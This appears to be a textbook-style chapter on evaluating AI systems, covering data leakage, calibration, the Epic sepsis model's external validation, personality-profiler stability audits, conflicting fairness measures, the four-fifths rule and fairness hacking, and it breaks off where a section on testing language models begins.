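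Researchers who train models to detect illness from recordings cut each recording into short segments to get thousands of cases from a few people. If segments from one person end up in both the training and the test set, the model can learn to recognise the person instead of the illness. On a dataset of 28 people, half of them with schizophrenia, one model scored 97% when the segments were split at random, but 65% when each person's segments were all in either the training or the test set.

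Findings differ between reviews, even of similar research. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for sound methodology. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies at low risk of leakage. That rating relied on what the studies reported about their data splits, and an error in the code may not be visible in the paper.

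An assessor with access to the data can check more than a reader of papers can. They can search for people who appear in both the training and test sets, and find out when each input becomes available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored a value, because other dates in a medical record can be misleading. A surprisingly high score is a good reason to check which features the model relies on most.

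### Choosing the measure and the threshold

The right measure depends on how rare the outcome is. Only 2% of the admissions in Ramadan and colleagues' data ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be 98% accurate. The AUC avoids this problem and doesn't depend on a threshold. But organisations use a threshold to make decisions, so the assessor also needs the true positive rate and the precision at that threshold.

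The developers should choose the threshold on the validation set. Trying every threshold on the test set and reporting the best one is another form of leakage. Fixing a rule for choosing the threshold in advance is often more practical than fixing a number. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* for a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One rule required the model to catch at least 80% of cases, another required a precision of at least 15%, and a third balanced true and false positives.

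The third rule led to a threshold of 9 on a scale from 0 to 100. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to check about nine flagged patients to find one case. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed case does, so a hospital should agree on the pass mark with the staff who would do the checking.

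### The margin of error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different result. For an accuracy of p on n independent cases, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. Suppose that the hiring tool is right about 90% of 200 test cases. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, so the margin is about 4 percentage points, and the true accuracy plausibly lies between 86% and 94%. If the employer's pass mark is 85%, the tool passes.

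Suppose that 20 of those applicants are over 55, and the tool is right about 18 of them. The accuracy is again 90%, but the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.067 and the margin is about 13 points. This gives a range of 77% to 103%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the formula is only rough for small samples. The Wilson interval, which works better here, gives about 70% to 97%. The tool might be much worse for older applicants, and this test would not reveal it.

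Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. To get a margin of 4 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the employer needs about 200 of its members. That requires a test set of 2,000, unless the employer deliberately collects more cases from that group. For a true positive rate, n includes only the real positives.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Cutting 12-minute recordings from 28 people into five-second segments produces about 4,000 cases. At 90% accuracy, the formula would give a margin of less than 1 point for 4,000 cases, but 11 points if the sample is counted as 28 people. Both margins cover only sampling error, not errors in the labels or differences between the test set and real use.

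### Calibration

A model can rank people well and still be wrong about the probabilities. It is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 40% chance, about 40% turn out to be positive. Suppose that the hiring tool states each applicant's chance of being suitable:

| Stated chance | Applicants | Expected number suitable | Real number suitable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 70 | 56 (8%) | 2 points |
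| 40% | 200 | 80 | 64 (32%) | 8 points |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 80 (80%) | 10 points |

The tool leads the employer to expect 240 suitable applicants when there are 200. The calibration error, a common summary, is the average of the gaps weighted by the number of people in each row: 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 points, or 0.04.

The developers could repair this by changing the stated chances to 8%, 32% and 80% and checking the result on new data. This wouldn't change the order of the applicants or the AUC. A bank that sets interest rates from the chance of default needs the repair, but an employer who interviews the top 100 applicants doesn't. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a tool that gave every applicant a 20% chance would have a calibration error of zero here but would give no basis for ranking them.

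A summary measure of calibration error needs to be compared with the base rate. Dutta and colleagues report an error of 0.05 for the sepsis scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, under the definition of sepsis that the developers had used in training. Only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis by this definition, so a model that put everybody's risk at zero would have a smaller error, 0.029. As Dutta and colleagues warn, a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

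### Results for different kinds of case

A model can score well overall but poorly on the cases that matter most. In Dutta and colleagues' study, a sepsis model's overall AUC was 0.89. Of the patients in the study, 68% went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. Much of the overall figure therefore came from distinguishing very ill patients from those well enough to go home, which doctors can mostly do without help.

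A threshold can also work differently from one group to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product at three Boston-area hospitals with a threshold of 25. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 32% of the patients without sepsis. Among those under 34, it caught 35% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1%. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the 35% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A hospital could set different thresholds by age, or tell staff not to be reassured by the absence of an alert for a young patient.

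### Changing inputs that should not matter

In a perturbation test, the assessor changes a detail that should make no difference and runs the model again. For a hiring tool, the assessor could change the file type of a CV or the order of its sections. For a hospital model, they could add a small error to a blood pressure reading. If 14 out of 200 applicants move from interview to rejection or the reverse when the assessor saves their CVs in another format, 7% of the decisions depended on the format.

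Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, did this with two personality profilers, Humantic AI (discussed in the last section) and its competitor Crystal. Both accept either a CV or a LinkedIn page. The vendors advertised accuracies of 80% or more without explaining how they had measured them.

The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 in total and had no access to the models. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, who supplied CVs, LinkedIn pages and in some cases Twitter accounts. They then listed the assumptions built into the vendors' products. For example, an employer can rank one candidate by CV and another by LinkedIn page, so the same person's CV and LinkedIn page should receive similar scores.

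Their main measure was the rank correlation between the scores from the two versions of the input. It is 1 if both versions produce the same order of candidates, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and negative if one tends to reverse the other. They took their pass mark from a standard textbook on psychological testing, which sets 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable. The table gives the range across the traits that each product scores.

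| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same CV, run again at once) | Identical | Above 0.95 |
| Nothing (same CV, a month later) | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn page instead of the CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| LinkedIn page 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

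Some of Crystal's scores for "steadiness" rose from about 30 to about 60 when the CV was a PDF instead of plain text, and others fell by half. These changes largely cancelled out. The median score was 22 or 23 in every run, so an assessor who compared only medians would have missed these changes.

The way Humantic AI handled LinkedIn links partly explains its last three results. When a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, the product took its information from LinkedIn and associated the email address with that LinkedIn profile. The researchers later submitted a CV that was blank except for the email address and got the same personality profile back. For the 27 students whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations between CV and LinkedIn scores ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

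Some of the comparisons are less reliable than others. Humantic AI scored the CVs with and without links about four months apart, so an update to the model could account for some of the difference. People also edit their LinkedIn pages, so a new score after eight months might be fair if the profile has changed. Crystal's comparison of CVs with LinkedIn pages is the most convincing, because the researchers ran both on the same day. The students were also a small and unusually similar group. Even with these limitations, the file-format result is hard to defend, because an applicant's personality doesn't depend on how they save a document.

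#### Why a stable score can still be wrong

Crystal gave identical scores when the researchers submitted the same CV a month later. A program that scored applicants' "steadiness" by counting the letters in their surnames would do the same. Stability shows that a tool measures something consistently, but not that it measures personality or anything related to the job.

According to the theory behind psychological tests, if two equally good versions of a test correlate at r and their errors are random, neither version can correlate with anything else at more than √r. Crystal's scores for "dominance" correlated at 0.23 between CVs and LinkedIn pages, which would limit their correlation with job performance to about √0.23 = 0.48. This figure is approximate because the audit used rank correlations. For a perfectly stable score the limit is 1, but its actual correlation with job performance could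 still be zero.

A tool can therefore fail for instability alone, and Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product is a valid instrument for hiring decisions. A stable tool would still need a study comparing its scores with people's later job performance. The publisher of DiSC, the personality scheme that both products use, advises against using it to screen applicants.

### Testing somewhere else: the Epic sepsis model

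External validation means testing a system on data from places, people or times not used in its development. The sepsis model in the examples above is one of the most thoroughly studied cases. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

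Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Their figures for a threshold of 6 fill in the familiar four cells:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 6 or above | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
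| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, with a precision of 12%. Alerts would be most useful for patients whom staff had not treated in time, and the model identified 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Different definitions of sepsis explain much of the gap between 0.76 and 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff had already recognised. It also used antibiotics as an input, which resembles the leakage in the blood-pressure study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition with little clinical use.

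Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital couldn't have relied on the average either.

#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that a hospital can tune on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems.

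| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Share of cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | Set at 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | Set at 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2024 | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2024 | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

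This time the independent results broadly agree with the developer's, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. The 60% figure is not a finding, because the researchers chose it so that they could compare sites. The threshold needed to reach it ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could catch far fewer cases than it expected.

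The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% amounts to 42% of the total.

The results also depend on how the outcome is defined and which scores are counted. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so that its scores couldn't influence the staff, and tested the scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. When they kept only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common early step when they suspect sepsis, the AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75. Some of the model's measured performance therefore came from scores produced after doctors had begun to investigate.

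Tuttle and colleagues evaluated a sepsis prediction model both per patient and per hour. The usual per-patient method takes each patient's highest score and measures how well it separates those who develop sepsis from those who don't. For patients with sepsis, the researchers counted only the eight hours before it began, which excluded earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. When the researchers instead measured how well each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

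The other two studies of the second version also scored individual predictions and found smaller drops, to 0.84 in Dutta and colleagues' data and to between 0.75 and 0.85 in the four health systems. Both used locally adapted models, and their calculations differed from Tuttle and colleagues', so it isn't clear how much of the 0.62 is due to the missing local tuning. Either way, a hospital should test the model on its own patients and count alerts the way its staff will receive them.

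### What a good test result leaves open

These tests show how a model behaves on the sampled cases and, within the margin of error, on similar ones. They rely on the labels being correct. In the four-system study, patients counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given them antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would count as not having it, and a correct alert about that patient would count as a false one. Doctors would have to read a sample of the records and judge for themselves who had sepsis, because more data labelled the same way would have the same problem. Similarly, someone had to question the target of the hospital-cost algorithm in the last section.

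The tests also assess only the scores, not how people use them or what effects they have. None of the Epic studies measured whether the alerts led to earlier treatment or fewer deaths, and in two of them the staff never saw the alerts. Rhea and colleagues could not see what employers did with the personality scores. Employers might glance at them before an interview or reject everyone outside the top 25.

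## Testing whether the system treats groups fairly

To test for fairness, an assessor fills in the four cells from the hiring example once for each group and compares the results. The hard part is deciding which results should be equal. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another even when the arithmetic is correct, and people who disagree about whether a system is fair are often using different measures.

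### The main measures

The table compares group A, which the tool selects more often, with group B. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| Measure | Formula | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Selection rate of B / selection rate of A | A hurdle that keeps out far more of one group needs a good reason |
| Difference in selection rates | Selection rate of A − selection rate of B | Groups should get the same share of opportunities |
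| Equal true positive rates | TPR of A = TPR of B | Suitable people should have the same chance, whatever their group |
| Equalised odds | TPR of A = TPR of B, and FPR of A = FPR of B | Unsuitable people should have the same chance too |
| Equal precision | Precision for A = precision for B | A recommendation should mean the same for both groups |
| Calibration within groups | Of the people with a stated chance s, a share s are positive in A and in B | A score should mean the same for both groups |

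An assessor can calculate the impact ratio and the difference in selection rates just by counting who applied and who was selected. The other four measures require labels showing who was really suitable. These labels come from recruiters' judgments, so any prejudice in those judgments carries over into the measures.

The ratio and the difference between selection rates can also lead to different conclusions. If a tool selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.5 but the difference is only one percentage point. If it selects 95% and 80%, the ratio is closer to parity at 0.84, but the difference is 15 percentage points and the tool rejects members of the second group four times as often as members of the first.

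The impact ratio comes from American employment law, where it serves as evidence of disparate impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, starts its history of the idea with the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both kept out Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

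A disparate impact case now has three steps. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. A low impact ratio therefore helps the complainant with the first step but doesn't settle the case.

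The measures that use labels have a different justification. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if a score of 60% means a real chance of 70% in one group and 50% in another, whoever uses the scores has a reason to treat the groups differently. Calibration within groups removes that reason. The case for equal error rates is that innocent members of one group have done nothing to deserve higher risk scores than innocent members of another.

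### One model, two passes and two failures

Suppose that the hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each group. The base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 | |
| True positives | 400 | 160 | |
| False positives | 100 | 40 | |
| Precision | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% | Equal |
| True positive rate | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% | Equal |
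| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% | Unequal |
| Selection rate | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | Ratio 0.4 |

The tool passes the tests for equal precision and equal true positive rates. It fails equalised odds because the false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, and its impact ratio is half the minimum set by the four-fifths rule. By choosing different tests, the vendor and a critic could both report accurate results and reach opposite conclusions about whether the tool is fair.

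False positives can hurt either group, depending on how the tool is used. In hiring, a false positive is an interview for an unsuitable applicant, so group B is worse off because its unsuitable applicants are less likely to get one. If the tool predicted crime, the same numbers would hurt group A, because harmless people in that group would be four times as likely as those in group B to be labelled high-risk.

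The same measure can be calculated in different ways. The software in one of the studies below reports equalised odds as the larger of the two gaps, here 15 points. Kazim and colleagues list a version that averages the gaps, which gives 7.5 points. Averaging is risky because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If a tool's true positive rate were 20 points lower for one group and its false positive rate 20 points higher for that group, it would score zero, the same as a tool with no gaps.

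### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from how the four cells fit together. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. The number of true positives is TPR × p × N. Precision is the share of true positives among everyone selected, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who are really negative gives the false positive rate:

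FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a public dispute. In the hiring example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which produces the false positive rates of 20% and 5%. As long as the base rates differ and the tool makes some false positives, retraining cannot make all three measures equal across the groups. The selection rate is p × TPR / PPV, so when precision and true positive rates are equal, the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates.

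The dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the identity would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because the tool also gave a high-risk label to a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones.

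Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores with no threshold applied. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives in both groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are positives. Let x be the average score of the positives and y the average score of the negatives, both the same across the two groups. Calibrated scores add up to the number of positives, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. Rearranging gives y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. The result doesn't depend on where the scores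 come from, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

### Living with the conflict

One reply is to choose the fairness measure that suits the decision. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can make sense in hiring and university admissions, where a law may even require them, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. The choice also depends on what happens to the people selected. If a court sentences defendants labelled high-risk to 12 months and everyone else to 2 months, a difference in false positive rates leads to a difference in average sentences among people who wouldn't have reoffended. With false positive rates of 20% in one group and 5% in the other, that difference is 15% of 10 months, or a month and a half. But some federal courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there an assessor would worry more about the people the tool misses.

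Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which measure should be given up when measures conflict. Context narrows the choice but does not always settle it. For example, an employer and a rejected applicant can both understand hiring well and still disagree about whether precision matters more than an equal share of interviews.

Another reply is to accept small gaps. If the base rates in the hiring example were 22% and 20%, equal precision and equal true positive rates would produce false positive rates of 5.6% and 5% and an impact ratio of 0.91, which hardly anyone would object to. However, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can nearly meet their three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

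With base rates of 50% and 20%, the gaps can't all be small. In the next table, group A is unchanged and group B's true positive rate stays at 80%, but the employer interviews more unsuitable people from group B.

| Unsuitable people selected from B | Precision for B (A: 80%) | FPR for B (A: 20%) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 5% | 0.40 |
| 80 | 67% | 10% | 0.48 |
| 160 | 50% | 20% | 0.64 |

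The two gaps become equal at about 11 points each. The last row satisfies equalised odds only because the tool has become worse at judging group B, and it still fails the four-fifths rule.

The base rates may be wrong. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, and the police don't watch every neighbourhood equally closely. If recruiters overlooked good candidates in group B, its measured base rate would be too low. The mathematics holds for whatever labels the assessor uses, so it can't show how much of the difference between the groups is real. Before accepting a conflict as unavoidable, an assessor should ask how people produced the labels, as in the health-care case where low spending hid illness.

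### The four-fifths rule and the role of chance

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. A higher ratio can still count as adverse impact if the difference between groups is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. Agencies may also disregard a ratio below 0.8 if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual.

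DCI Consulting (2010) names two common tests of significance. The z test divides the difference between the selection rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups had equal chances of selection, z would be above about 2 or below about −2 less than 5% of the time.

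Suppose an employer selects 20 of 30 men and 15 of 30 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75, which breaks the rule. But the overall selection rate, r, is 35/60, so the denominator of z is 0.127 and z is 0.167 / 0.127 = 1.3. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a 29% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the employer selects 200 of 300 men and 150 of 300 women, the ratio is still 0.75, but z is 4.1 and chance is no longer a believable explanation.

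The ratio alone is unreliable in small samples. If two groups of 30 people have the same 50% chance of selection, the ratio still falls below 0.8 about 38% of the time. With 300 people in each group, this happens less than 1% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* simulated many selection rounds and also found frequent false alarms. Adding a significance test removed many of them.

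The result of a significance test depends on the sample size as well as the size of the difference. If the true selection rates are 67% and 50%, a z test with 30 people in each group would miss the difference roughly three times in four. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* warned that the four-fifths rule also misses many real differences. In very large samples, almost any difference is significant. Selection rates of 50% and 48% among 10,000 people each give a z of 2.8, although the ratio is 0.96. US courts have used both significance tests and the four-fifths rule, which often give conflicting results. An assessor should report the ratio, the difference and its margin of error together, and should not call a system fair just because the difference is not significant.

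The rule's future is uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional. The office argued that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cited New Haven, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In the office's view, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who accepted that view might find it risky to act on a low impact ratio at all.

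The opinion advises the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, and is not a court ruling. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires applies equally to software that scores CVs.

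The EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretation of the Guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Congress's ban on disparate impact would remain, and applicants and state regulators could still sue. Employers would lose an official method for proving that a test is job-related, so their own records may become more important.

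### Combined groups and repeated tests

A tool can pass for each sex and each race and still fail people who belong to a particular combination. Suppose that it selects from 400 applicants as follows:

| | Women | Men | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 1 for sex and 1 for race, but 0.43 for Black women compared with white women. Pooling different jobs into one figure can similarly hide disparities.

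Groups quickly become small when an assessor checks every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and five age bands make 70 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would leave an average of about 14 in each. The assessor can set a minimum group size for calculating rates and read the individual files of people in smaller groups. If the assessment left those groups out without saying so, readers would not know they were missing.

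More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If an assessor runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair tool, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would need a p-value of 0.25% or less, which corresponds to a z of about 3.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023) tried this in *Fairness Hacking*, using an American survey of medical spending. They trained a model to predict how much care people use and compared its results across 134 yes-or-no characteristics, including race. The table shows the differences for race in percentage points, with the range of plausible values before and after correcting for all 134 comparisons.

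| Measure | Difference | Usual range | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three differences are significant at first. After the correction, the ranges for the true positive rate and the error rate include zero, so only the difference in selection rates remains significant. (The paper's text instead names the error rate as the survivor, which doesn't match these ranges.)

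The correction guards against false alarms, but a company could abuse it. The company could test a hundred irrelevant characteristics alongside race, widening the range for race until the difference was no longer statistically significant. The list of comparisons should therefore be short, and the assessor should be able to justify each group on it.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

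All of these measures require data on which group each person belongs to, and employers often don't have that data for everyone. An employer that records race and sex only for the people it hires can't calculate each group's selection rate, because it doesn't know how many people in each group applied.

Assessors may soon have fewer official records to work with. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger American employers count their staff by job category, sex and race. Those reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they were never enough for this kind of test. More importantly for assessors, the EEOC also has a separate plan, according to the National Law Review, to drop the duty to keep the records needed to analyze selection by race, sex and ethnicity.

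Some assessors fill the gaps by guessing a person's race or sex from a name, an address or a photograph, but wrong guesses can hide a real disparity. Suppose that a tool selects 50% of the 900 applicants in group A and 35% of the 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.70. A method that guesses correctly for 90% of each group labels 90 members of B as B, but also 90 members of A, so half of the people it labels B are in the wrong group. The selection rate is then 42.5% for people labeled B and 49.8% for people labeled A. The ratio appears to be 0.85, so the tool passes.

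This calculation assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool marks down CVs with names that are common in group B, and the assessor guesses from names, the people easiest to identify are also those the tool treats worst, so the test could exaggerate the disparity for the group as a whole. To correct the result, the assessor can ask a sample of applicants to state their group, then measure how often the guesses are wrong for selected and rejected people separately. The margin of error must widen to include the uncertainty in the correction. People who decline to answer may also differ from those who reply, so the assessor should report how many selected and how many rejected applicants did not answer.

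### How the analyst's choices change the verdict

Every test so far involves choosing which people to include, how to group them and which measure to report. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) tested how much such choices matter. They used US census data on low-income people under 65 to predict who has public health insurance. They produced 61,440 versions of the system by combining nine design decisions, such as how to group ages and where to set the threshold.

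The researchers then evaluated each version in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They either compared white people with everyone else together or compared every pair of racial groups and took the largest gap. They included or left out certain groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles only. They always measured the larger gap in equalised odds, which runs from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

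For 94.5% of the versions, the best and worst results differed by at least 0.9. One version with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.64 under the researchers' standard method and a perfect 0 under another, so someone could present that model as fair just by choosing the second method.

Part of this spread probably comes from tiny groups. The census data distinguish nine racial groups, and the smallest makes up about 0.01% of the training data. When a group has only a few members in the test data, its true positive rate can easily be 0 or 1 by luck, and the measure is the largest gap between any two groups. Combining all the minorities into one group hides such gaps, along with any real ones. The researchers also advise against some of the options, such as leaving out minority groups. A spread of 0.9 therefore shows how much a determined person could change the result, and careful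 assessors who disagree in good faith would probably differ by less. The study also covers only one prediction task.

The design decisions had large effects too, including some that few people would connect with fairness. How the researchers balanced the groups when splitting the data into training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation in the fairness measure. The interaction between this choice and the threshold explained another 31.3%. Accuracy and fairness were only weakly related, so a developer could often choose a fairer version without giving up much accuracy.

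Switching measures can also change the result of a fairness test. When Meding and Hagendorff applied 12 measures to their medical-spending model, eight indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. They define fairness hacking as searching through measures or groups for a convenient result and reporting only that one. Their examples, like Simson and colleagues' results, show that this is possible but not how often companies do it.

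Meding and Hagendorff mainly recommend choosing the groups and measures before seeing the results. The assessor writes them down, explains why each suits the decision, and reports a margin of error for every result. Meding and Hagendorff also suggest registering the plan with a neutral party, as some researchers in psychology and medicine do. The plan should also specify the test population, how to combine small groups, and how to handle missing data, since these details changed Simson and colleagues' results. The assessor can still report unexpected findings as exploratory and test them again on new data.

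A dishonest company could run the tests privately first and register a plan that it knows the system will pass. Simson and colleagues' remedy makes this harder by having the assessor publish the results of every reasonable evaluation, so that readers can see whether the chosen one is unusual. This takes little extra work for a finished model, because the predictions stay the same and a computer only has to recalculate the measures. A client or regulator can ask for these results even if the vendor has already chosen a preferred evaluation.

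## Checking language models and other general-purpose systems

The tests described so far suit a system that has a single task and a set of past cases with known answers. A large language model has neither. It writes text in response to almost any request, and developers increasingly use it as an agent that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools.

A language model's outputs are open-ended, so there is often no answer key. Two good summaries of the same document may share no sentences, so someone has to read both to grade them. There is also no fixed set of cases to test on. A hospital can test a sepsis model on last year's patients, but nobody can list the requests that a chatbot will receive next year.

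Many products can also run on one model, each with its own instructions, tools and filters. In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted organisations. When a filter stops a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. A test result therefore applies only to the tested combination of model, instructions and safeguards, and an employer who builds a CV screener on a language model has to test its own combination.

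### What a developer checks before release

A system card is a technical report in which a developer describes how it built and tested an AI system. Because it is the developer's own account, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared how far an outsider could verify the cards of several companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The table sorts some of its checks by stage.

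| Stage | What Anthropic examined | Example |
|---|---|---|
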